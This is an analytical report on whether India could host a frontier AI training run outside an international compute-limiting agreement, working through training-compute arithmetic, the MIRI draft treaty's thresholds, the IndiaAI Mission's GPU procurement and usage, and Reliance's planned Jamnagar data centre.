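# Could and would India train frontier AI outside an international agreement?

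## What would training frontier AI outside an agreement involve?

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached. Developers in the United States and China build most of them. Each is produced by a training run, a single computation in which thousands of linked chips process data for weeks or months. The run adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. No binding international agreement limits such runs. Researchers have drafted treaties that would, and in November 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the British prime minister each called for looser common rules.

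An agreement would bind only the states that join it, so its value would depend partly on what other states can do. India is the world's most populous country, has nuclear weapons and never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its ability to keep training frontier AI as a non-party (a state with no duties under the agreement) would depend first on the resources a training run requires and on which runs the agreement restricts.

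### The inputs of a training run

Most developers train on GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia is the main supplier. The chips normally sit in one cluster with very fast links between them. Each chip handles only part of the model or the data and has to exchange results with the others at every step, so slow links would leave the chips idle.

The usual measure of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

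total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100, the common unit for counting chips of different makes, has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format. For 10,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of peak, the sum is

10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The 40% is the most uncertain of these numbers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15% to 35% for the main phase of training at two Chinese companies, whose chips had slower links than the H100. At 20%, the same 10,000 chips would need 180 days.

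The result is close to the frontier of 2023. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, the formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for that training run.

Renting the chips for the worked example would cost $32 million to $65 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu use. That covers one successful run by a team that already knows what to do, and learning what to do costs far more. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of its released models. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. At those ratios, the full compute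 bill for the example would be somewhere between $140 million and $700 million. A latecomer might hope for the lower end, since it can copy what has worked for the leaders. MiniMax's high share is consistent with that idea, but Z.ai's is not, and three companies are too few to settle it.

Electricity is a minor constraint for a cluster of 10,000 H100s but a major one at the frontier. Epoch AI puts Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 gigawatts for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. At that ratio, 10,000 H100s would draw about 16 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build.

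Training frontier AI also requires skilled people and data. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Training data can come from public, licensed or synthetic text and code, or from another company's model, which is called distillation. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model from scratch without distilling another company's model. Anthropic has said that MiniMax did distill Claude models, extracting more than 13 million exchanges from them.

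### The frontier in late 2026

The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025. The run used about 16 times as much compute as the worked example and would take four years on ten thousand H100s.

The largest training runs today are probably bigger than any on record. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest runs of late 2026 would exceed 10^27 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that a run of that size needs at least 200,000 GPUs. That many H100s running at 40% of peak performance would take nearly five months. All these figures are estimates, and where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's scores on standard tests.

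Some single sites already hold chips on this scale. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. A developer that could use all of it for training at the same efficiency would finish the 90-day example in about 14 hours. A year earlier, Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre at the time could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month.

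The most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. The cost of a frontier run rises about 3.5-fold a year. Companies' total budgets are far larger. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though that sum also covers inference, the running of finished models for customers.

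While the frontier rises, the compute needed to match any fixed level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, on the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite. The savings come unevenly from better model designs, training methods and data. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself. At that threefold yearly rate, a capability that requires 3 × 10^25 FLOP today would require 10^25 in a year and about 10^24 in a little over three years.

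Developers have mostly put these savings into more capable models, which is why spending and efficiency have grown together. There are exceptions, such as GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected compute to rise again with OpenAI's next flagship model. A country with few chips also cannot make up the difference by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of resources, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods overtakes them.

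A latecomer with a cluster of fixed size can train a better model each year but still falls further behind the leaders. If an agreement halted the leaders, the gap would stop growing, and the cost of matching them would keep falling wherever research continued.

### Where an agreement would draw the line

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is among the strictest and most detailed. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each would hold a veto over the coalition's technical body.

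The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, data and an estimate of the compute before starting, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as best guesses, open to revision.

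The draft would also require every cluster with more than the capacity of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Each state would register its clusters within 120 days and update the register every 90 days. The size limit is meant to make cheating slow. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24. The draft's figure of around a week for 10^22 operations assumes full speed.

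Applying the formula to different thresholds shows how much depends on the choice.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days at 40% of peak | What lies at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3 | Approval begins in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
| 10^24 | 325 | Prohibition begins in the same draft |
| 3 × 10^25 | 10,000 | The worked example, slightly above GPT-4 |
| 10^26 | 32,500 | The first model passed this in February 2025 |
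| 5 × 10^26 | 163,000 | Grok 4 |
| 10^27 | 325,000 | Below the largest runs of late 2026, if the trend held |

Under the MIRI draft, a few hundred chips in India would be enough for a prohibited training run, and a cluster of 10,000 would exceed the limit within three days. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, the same cluster could train a model for years without exceeding it. A fixed limit also covers more developers over time. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

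A non-party could also violate a low cap without advancing the frontier. The MIRI draft would leave existing models in use, including 50 to 100 that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. With today's methods, a run slightly over the cap would produce a model weaker than those. To surpass them, a non-party would need a run closer in size to those in the bottom rows of the table, or several years of improvements in methods.

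Other drafts also use a compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop runs above a critical threshold, either through export controls and licences or through restrictions built into the hardware. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats a compute threshold as a first filter for models that may pose high risk. It also records a dispute over whether to count only the compute used in initial training or to add later refinement and inference. One of the treaties it reviews would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the threshold.

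The official proposals of November 2026 are much looser. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries might start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). A day later he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify their risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

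On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to support the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants a deal in 2027, when Britain presides over the G20, which includes India. The planned "Manchester Compact" would cover independent safety checks, incident reporting and people's ability to intervene, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

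Press accounts of the two initiatives mention no cap on training compute. If either became binding in that form, a frontier training run in India would be lawful whether or not India joined, and staying out would let the developer avoid only the tests, reports and inspections. Discussion at the Barbados summit also went against chip controls. Xinhua quotes no one there in favour of restricting supply. Participants asked for shared regional pools of GPUs, and the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build AI on its own terms.

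### The haven argument

A haven, in this debate, is the territory of a non-party where developers could carry out training that the agreement forbids or supervises. Havens are a worry because a dangerous model is presumed to endanger everyone, wherever it was trained. If that is right, stopping most developers only gives the lead to those who remain. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain about six months. A pause by both, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up.

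The estimate of a couple of years is weak because it comes from comparing models that different countries have produced under present conditions, in which followers can buy American chips and learn from the leaders' newest work. A serious agreement would interfere with both. Under the MIRI draft, members would deny AI chips to non-parties, back this with export controls and sanctions, and be allowed to disrupt a dangerous project if those measures failed. Its drafters expect that a coalition led by the United States and China would attract nearly every other state.

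Chip denial does little about the chips a country already has. The MIRI team stresses that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, so India's stock on the day the agreement took effect would matter as much as its later imports. Smaller data centres are also harder to detect. The draft's commentary suggests that intelligence services could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100s. For smaller ones, it relies on domestic authorities with access to sales records and powers to compel reports. The coalition would have no such authority working for it in a country outside the agreement, and a forbidden run can be done with 325 chips, far fewer than foreign agencies could expect to find.

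The MIRI text mentions India in a footnote on nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, but note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without signing it and that North Korea did so after leaving. They add that a non-signatory creating even one superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. The footnote is about treaties with holdouts and offers no evidence about India's plans for AI. But India has by far the largest economy of the four countries, which makes it the obvious candidate to host a large cluster outside an agreement.

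### Three routes to a run on Indian soil

"India trains a frontier model" could describe three different kinds of project. The first is a state programme, in which the government would decide to train the model, pay for it and answer for it to other countries. The closest existing programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which is publicly run and contracts private companies to offer GPUs to Indian users. A government could also keep the project secret and give it priority access to electricity, neither of which a private firm can arrange for itself.

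An Indian company might train frontier AI for commercial reasons, with the government merely choosing not to stop it. The company would not have to own chips, since Denain and Wu note that MiniMax rents all its research compute from cloud providers. But the MIRI draft requires each member to prevent forbidden training runs by any entity within its jurisdiction, which would include an Indian company renting a cluster in a member state. The company would therefore have to use a cluster in India or another country outside the agreement.

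The remaining possibility is that a foreign developer rents computing capacity in India. Renting is already common in the industry, and some of the largest developers mainly use chips that belong to other companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The developer could bring the staff, methods and money that India might lack, and India would need to supply only the site, the power and its consent. But a company based in a member state would probably remain under that state's jurisdiction wherever it rented. To escape an American ban, an American developer would have to move its headquarters and key researchers as well as renting in India, and find a supplier willing to keep providing chips.

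## How much computing power has the IndiaAI Mission secured?

If the Indian state ran a frontier training project itself, it would probably start with the IndiaAI Mission, which already subsidises computing for AI. The Cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is 10 million), or about $1.25 billion at the time. According to the announcement on PMIndia, the prime minister's website, a public-private partnership would provide at least 10,000 GPUs for start-ups and researchers.

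### The budget and the spending

Compute takes the largest share of the mission's budget, ₹4,563.36 crore or 44%. *इंडिया एआई मिशन का कार्यान्वयन* (2026), a reply to Parliament from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), gives the full breakdown. Indian foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) get ₹1,971.37 crore, start-up financing gets ₹1,942.5 crore, and safety work gets ₹20.46 crore, or 0.2%. The five-year compute budget is about $550 million, roughly a ninth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 alone.

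The Mission has spent far less than planned. *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (Menon, 2026), from the think tank PRS Legislative Research, reports that the government budgeted ₹552 crore for the financial year 2024-25 and spent ₹19 crore. It budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025-26, later cut its estimate to ₹800 crore, and set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026-27. If the Mission spends the ₹800 crore and the ₹1,000 crore in full, it will have used about 18% of its five-year budget by March 2027. The blog veda.ng, citing a parliamentary reply, reports that the Mission had received ₹400.94 crore by 9 February 2026.

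One critic quoted by ThePrint called the 2026-27 figure a worrying contraction after talk of expanding the Mission to ₹20,000 crore. But another, Raman Jit Singh Chima of the digital-rights group Access Now, pointed out that it was still higher than the previous year's revised estimate.

The number of GPUs has grown despite low state spending because private companies pay for the chips. The state starts paying only when approved users rent them.

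### How the bidding works

In August 2024 MeitY invited companies to offer GPUs over the cloud. Nineteen applied, and ten passed the technical evaluation. Each quoted an hourly price for every type of chip it could supply, with separate prices for on-demand use and for bookings of one, six or twelve months. The ministry opened the price bids on 22 January 2025.

The lowest bid for each chip type (called L1 in Indian procurement) then became the rate for that type. The lowest bidder joined the panel of suppliers first, and the others could join if they matched its price. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) lists the results. E2E Networks made the lowest bid for a single H100 in the SXM version, which suits large training clusters, at ₹170 an hour on demand or ₹139 with a six-month booking. The ministry put the on-demand market price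 at ₹480 an hour.

The companies own the GPUs and run them in their own data centres. Their contracts last 36 months, with an option to extend them by 12. Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies apply for access through an online portal, and the Mission pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill.

Developers of foundation models may get better terms. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* relayed a report that the state would cover all their compute costs. But it also lists a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore for the start-up Sarvam AI on a bill of ₹246.71 crore, or 40%.

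Ministers usually quote ₹65 for an hour on one GPU. That is an average across all chip types after the subsidy, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). H100s cost users ₹92 an hour, 40% less than the ₹153 on-demand rate from the second bidding round. That was a little over $1, well below the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for renting a GPU.

So the government has obtained mostly a right to low prices for approved users. To use the chips for its own training run, it would have to book them under these contracts or negotiate new ones.

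The main exception is a machine for a government data centre in Delhi. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government has ordered a system of about 1.1 exaFLOPS, or 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, the machine is equivalent to about 1,100 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, it would take 26 days to pass 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft.

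### From 10,000 GPUs to 200,000

The ten companies in the first round offered 18,693 GPUs. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists 12,896 H100s among them and 1,480 of Nvidia's H200s, which have the same peak speed but more memory. The bidding also included AMD's MI300X and MI325X, Intel's Gaudi 2, Amazon's Trainium, and smaller Nvidia chips of little use for large training runs.

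Most of these GPUs were already in India. The government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament, that bidders had 14,461 of the 18,693 installed and ready for use. The Mission therefore made existing chips cheaper for certain users, and only part of its count adds to India's stock.

Some of the offers also fell away when companies had to match the lowest price. In March 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2025) that 14,517 GPUs were on offer at these lowest (L1) rates. By the end of May the first-round count had risen again to 18,417. A second round added 15,916, for a total of 34,333, according to the government press release *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (PIB, 2025). The second round included Nvidia's newer and faster B200, which the data-centre company Yotta offered at ₹323 an hour on demand.

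Only about half of the 34,333 were running in mid-June 2025, when officials met the suppliers to review progress. Outlook Business reports that the suppliers had installed just over 17,300. Jio Platforms, part of the Reliance group, and CtrlS had not yet deployed theirs and told officials their deadline was 7 August. If the February and June counts cover the same kinds of machine, the suppliers had added fewer than 3,000 GPUs in four months.

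A third round brought the total to 38,231 GPUs by March 2026, according to a minister's statement to Parliament reported in IANS's *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026). These GPUs are "onboarded", meaning a company has contracted to offer them through the Mission. PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) lists 1,050 TPUs, Google's own type of AI chip, in addition to the GPUs.

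The higher totals reported in the press are less certain. On 17 February 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would add 20,000 GPUs within a week, according to Republic World's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week* (2026). That would have brought the total to 58,000, but five weeks later the official count was still 38,231. According to another press report, the ministry is adding 24,000, for a total of 62,000, as part of a plan to reach 200,000. ANI's accounts of ministers' replies in July and August 2026 contain no new total.

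| Number of GPUs | Status | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | Planned | Cabinet target, March 2024 |
| 18,693 | Offered; 14,461 already installed | First-round bids, early 2025 |
| 34,333 | Contracted | After two rounds, May 2025 |
| 17,300 | Installed | Review meeting, June 2025 |
| 38,231 | Contracted | Statement to Parliament, March 2026 |
| 58,000 | Planned | 38,000 plus the 20,000 promised in February 2026 |
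| 62,000 | Reported, unconfirmed | 38,000 plus a reported 24,000 |
| 200,000 | Planned | Reported long-term goal |

### What the H100s could train

Suppose that all 12,896 H100s from the first round stood in one cluster and ran for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed:

12,896 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about twice the estimate for GPT-4 and a twelfth of the figure for Grok 4.

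No such cluster exists. The first round's chips belong to ten companies, and the Mission's suppliers have data centres in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar, most of them hundreds of kilometres apart. The H100 count may also be too high, since it comes from the original offers. CIO Insider reports that about 70% of the roughly 14,000 GPUs left after the price-matching were high-end models such as the H100, which would be about 10,000 chips.

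The chips are less scattered than the number of companies suggests, though. Yotta alone had 8,192 H100s, by CIO Insider's count. If it could link them all and stop serving its other customers, it could perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, slightly more than training GPT-4 took.

Yotta has already committed half that number to one customer, Sarvam, which received 4,096 H100s for six months, the Mission's largest allocation at the time. Running constantly at 40% of peak, those chips would also perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer would spend much of that on experiments. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 10% to 23% of the compute at OpenAI and MiniMax. At those shares, a final run on Sarvam's chips would use 2.4 to 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size would still be illegal under the MIRI draft, so India's existing subsidy programme would conflict with a strict agreement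 even if no one in India tried to reach the frontier.

The Mission's GPUs could not train a frontier model. Even if all 38,231 onboarded GPUs were H100s in one place, they would provide 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, less than a quarter of Grok 4's training compute.

### How much of the fleet is in use

By July 2026 the government had sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU-hours (a lakh is 100,000) for 237 projects, as ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports from a parliamentary reply. Spread across the onboarded fleet, that is strikingly little:

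9,318,000 GPU-hours ÷ 38,231 GPUs ≈ 244 hours, or about ten days

The average project received about 39,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 18 GPUs for 90 days.

But the figure almost certainly leaves out the large allocations for foundation models. At the six-month rate of ₹139 an hour, Sarvam's bill of ₹246.71 crore covers about 177 lakh GPU-hours, nearly twice the total for all 237 projects. The parliamentary reply also lists 20 foundation-model proposals separately from those projects.

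The subsidy figures support the same conclusion. At the average L1 rate of about ₹115, the 93.18 lakh hours would cost ₹107 crore before any subsidy, but *Number of Our Users*, a page on IndiaAI's portal, gives the total subsidy allocated as ₹1,325.87 crore. *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila Institution, found that more than 85% of the compute subsidy had gone to Indian generative models. It put the subsidy at over ₹1,100 crore and described it as disbursed, but the Mission had received only about ₹401 crore by then, so most of the subsidy must have been promised rather than paid.

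As a rough estimate that includes the model developers, the whole ₹1,325.87 crore would buy 104 days of the fleet's time if it were all spent on H100s at ₹139 an hour and the subsidy covered the full price. If the subsidy covered 40% and users paid the rest, it would support 260 days. Both figures are many times the ten days that the smaller projects account for, although the allocations cover well over a year.

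A letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers gives a more direct measure. According to veda.ng, which cites the Economic Times, companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, and the Mission had assigned 12,638 of them to users. Users were using 7,418, or 22% of the GPUs committed. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (March 2026) also reported that about a fifth were in use, probably from the same letter. It attributed this to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' shortage of money.

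Demand through the Mission was still weak in October 2026. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard. Yet two weeks later, in the same newspaper's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), founders and investors said chip deliveries to Indian companies were taking three or four months. Sheetal Lalwani, a co-founder of the payments company Juspay, said the firm could afford more GPUs but its suppliers were quoting delivery times of three to six months.

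Both accounts can be true. Juspay wants GPUs it chooses itself to run its products, while the Mission rents particular chips to approved applicants. A company can be short of GPUs while others in the Mission's pool sit idle, if the application takes too long or the available chips do not suit its work. Idle chips would help a government that wanted to start a training run quickly, provided enough of them were in one place.

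### Customers abroad and five years paid in advance

In response to weak demand, the government plans to encourage the companies to rent their GPUs to customers anywhere in the world, at commercial rates above the L1 price. The companies asked for this, and officials agreed in order to keep them profitable until Indian demand grows.

The change matters for whether a foreign developer might train a model in India, because the government would actively support renting chips to foreigners, at least while no agreement forbids it. Such rentals would also leave fewer chips available for a state project at short notice, since a foreign customer with a long booking could not easily be moved.

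The terms of the next bidding round, for 10,000 GPUs, will also change. Until now the Mission has subsidised GPU hours only as users took them up, so the companies bore the cost of idle chips. In the new round the government will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and allocate it to start-ups, researchers and others as they apply.

Running ten thousand GPUs around the clock for five years would supply 438 million GPU-hours. At the average L1 rate of ₹115 per GPU-hour, they would cost about ₹5,000 crore, more than the Mission's entire compute budget. At the two example rates an official gave Business Standard, the total would be about ₹2,500 crore (₹57 for Intel's Gaudi 2) or ₹7,400 crore (₹168 for AMD's MI300X). The purchase would also run past the Mission's five-year term. Unless the bids come in low, the government will have to find more money, buy fewer hours or choose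 weaker chips.

If the round goes ahead on these terms, the state will have much firmer control over compute than it has now. It will hold the rights to a fixed block of GPU time and could, in principle, assign all of it to one developer. If the GPUs were H100s in one cluster, that would be enough for a training run on the scale of GPT-4's. But the reported terms do not require a single site, and officials describe the purchase as a way to serve many small users.

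### Is compute the right thing to subsidise?

The physicist Nishant Sahdev writes in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026) that the Mission spends too much on chips and too little on data. He says that competition among chip companies makes computing cheaper every year whether or not India subsidises it, and that a GPU bought today will be nearly worthless in about eight years. He also argues that good data in Indian languages is getting scarcer because machine-written text is filling the web, privacy law is making collection harder, and some languages are losing their last fluent speakers. Sahdev would spend any additional money on recording speech and digitising archives, while keeping some subsidy for researchers and start-ups that cannot afford GPUs.

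The government argues that a lack of computing power had confined AI development to a few large institutions, and that shared GPUs open it to others. The delays that Juspay and others describe strengthen this argument somewhat, because falling world prices do not help a company that cannot get chips. But the delays do little to justify the Mission's own methods when most of its GPUs are idle. Faster approvals might help Indian developers more than another 10,000 chips would.

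Sahdev's argument about prices also depends on the goal. If India waits, it can get today's capabilities cheaply, but it will not catch up with a frontier whose costs keep rising. The case for spending more on data is strong for translation and public services, which are much of what the Mission supports, but it would be weak for a government that intended to train frontier models.

The Takshashila Institution suggests that another likely purpose of the subsidy is to create demand for data centres in India. The advance purchase fits that explanation well. One of the officials who described it to Business Standard said it would help the winning companies attract investors.

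## Could Reliance or another private data centre in India host a frontier training run?

Private companies are planning data centres in India that would each hold more computing power than the IndiaAI Mission has contracted in total. The most important for this question is at Jamnagar, on the coast of Gujarat, because an Indian company, Reliance Industries, is building it and plans to run its own chips there. Reliance is India's largest private company. It has its main oil refinery at Jamnagar and controls Jio, a telecom operator with 542 million subscribers.

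### The promises for Jamnagar

In August 2024 Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, told shareholders it would build "gigawatt-scale" data centres at Jamnagar, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Reliance Industries to build GW scale AI data center in Gujurat India*. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), enough to power about half a million of Nvidia's GB300 chips. AI Spectrum India's *Reliance Industries unveils 15 billion AI infrastructure investment in Gujarat* later put the cost at up to $15 billion and reported that construction had begun. Reliance would use about a quarter of the capacity itself and rent the rest to international cloud companies.

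By June 2026 Reliance was giving a date only for a much smaller first stage, 120 MW that would open by the end of the year, according to its *Transcript- RIL AGM- 19 June 2026* (2026). It was also bringing into service a first batch of GB300s, which it described as equivalent to more than 75,000 H100s. With the full 120 MW running, the total could rise to the equivalent of over 200,000 H100s.

Reliance will probably miss that date. On 30 October 2026 its finance chief, V. Srikanth, told an analyst that work on 44 MW of data centre capacity was under way and would take another four to six months, so it would finish between the end of February and the end of April 2027 (Reliance Industries, *Webcast & Transcript*, 2026). He said the company was "thinking about another 120-megawatt", but that this would take some time.

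Srikanth did not name the site, but he seems to have meant Jamnagar, and the 44 MW seems to be for the first batch of chips, because 44 MW is 37% of 120 MW and 75,000 is 37.5% of 200,000. If so, the first batch was not fully in service at the end of October, and the 120 MW that shareholders had heard about in June, which had a deadline then, was now only planned.

Reliance's accounts also show no sign of a gigawatt under construction. Srikanth described capital spending as almost flat from recent quarters. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. At those prices, the chips and related equipment for 44 MW would cost about $1.5 billion, which could fit into Reliance's budget, since it invested $15.2 billion in the year to March 2026. A full gigawatt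 would take more than three years of Reliance's entire investment at its 2025-26 rate. The reported $15 billion could pay for buildings and power equipment, but tenants would have to supply most of the chips.

### What the site could train

Reliance Industries gives its H100-equivalents "on an AI-inference basis", but a GB300 equals fewer H100s in training than in inference. The GB300's greatest advantage over the H100 is in a 4-bit number format that suits inference, in which it performs about 15 × 10^15 operations per second. The H100 has no 4-bit format and reaches about 2 × 10^15 in its fastest one, so one GB300 equals seven or eight H100s on this measure. Developers usually train in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, in which a GB300 is only about two and a half times as fast as an H100, with a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second.

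The claim of 200,000 H100-equivalents could therefore describe anything from 26,000 GB300s to 79,000, depending on how Reliance made the conversion. The site's electricity supply is a better guide. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72 that draw roughly 130 to 140 kilowatts, or just under 2 kilowatts per chip. Network equipment and storage bring the total to about 2 kilowatts, so 120 MW would run some 60,000 chips. In 90 days at 40% of peak speed, they could perform

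60,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP

That is almost the size of Grok 4's training run. For training, the 60,000 chips are equivalent to about 150,000 H100s, a quarter fewer than Reliance's figure. If the 120 MW also has to cover cooling, the site would hold about 50,000 chips and could perform 3.9 × 10^26 operations.

The assumed efficiency of 40% could be too high for a company that has never trained a model on this scale. At 20%, the same run would take 180 days. Training in an 8-bit format could recover much of the loss, because it doubles the chips' peak speed.

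The same formula gives a rough size for the other capacities that Reliance has discussed.

| Capacity | GB300s at 2 kW each | FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 MW, under way | 22,000 | 1.7 × 10^26 | A third |
| 120 MW, planned | 60,000 | 4.7 × 10^26 | About the same |
| 168 MW, leased to Meta | 84,000 | 6.5 × 10^26 | 1.3 times |
| 1 GW, the promise of 2024 | 500,000 | 3.9 × 10^27 | 8 times |

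Even the 44 MW would be a large step for India. A training run on that capacity could repeat GPT-4's training in about 11 days and would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than 13 hours.

It would still be far from the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, had 946 MW for its computers in September 2026. That is about eight times the planned 120 MW and more than 20 times the 44 MW. With its 1.5 million H100-equivalents, Colossus 2 could complete Jamnagar's 90-day run in about nine days.

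The 120 MW site could reach 10^27 FLOP in a little over six months of training, within the nine-month maximum that Epoch AI considers worthwhile. But the leading developers have probably passed 10^27 already. If their largest runs keep growing fivefold a year and the site opens at the end of 2027, those runs will exceed 5 × 10^27 FLOP by then.

An agreement that stopped the leaders would change this comparison. If methods kept improving at the historical rate, a run of 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP a year from now would match a run of 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP today. Jamnagar could then produce a model close to the level where the leaders stopped, if Reliance had the chips before the agreement took effect and a team able to use them.

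These figures also assume that the developer uses the whole site for one final training run. A developer with no other computing power would also need the site for experiments. In a year, 60,000 GB300s could perform about 1.9 × 10^27 operations. If 10% to 23% of those operations went to the final run, the share Denain and Wu found, that run would use between 2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26.

### Would Reliance use it for training?

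Reliance presents the site as infrastructure for serving Indian users. The company's plans include an AI companion, a business assistant for small merchants, and services for health, education and farming, all in 22 Indian languages. It also wants to host models inside India for companies and public bodies. These are mostly inference businesses. Some would need models adapted to Indian languages, but adapting an existing model takes a small fraction of the compute of a frontier training run.

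Reliance's partners already supply the most capable models it needs. Jio gives subscribers free access to Google's Gemini, and a joint venture with Meta adapts Meta's open-weight Llama models for Indian companies. Google and Meta have also owned shares in Jio Platforms since 2020. Training its own frontier model would put Reliance in competition with both partners and take chips away from services that earn money.

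Ambani's rhetoric is more ambitious. He told shareholders that India should create AI as well as consume it, and that self-sufficiency in AI should be a national mission. Reliance says it is hiring AI researchers and engineers. Its telecoms record gives this some weight, since Jio developed its own 5G equipment after years in which Indian operators bought theirs abroad. But a 5G network had an obvious market among Jio's own customers, while a frontier model would have to be better than Gemini, which those customers get for free.

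The network between racks could be another obstacle. Training needs very fast links between racks, but a single rack of 72 GB300s can hold a large model and answer requests by itself. A company that builds only for inference can therefore save money on those links, but would have to add them before a large training run.

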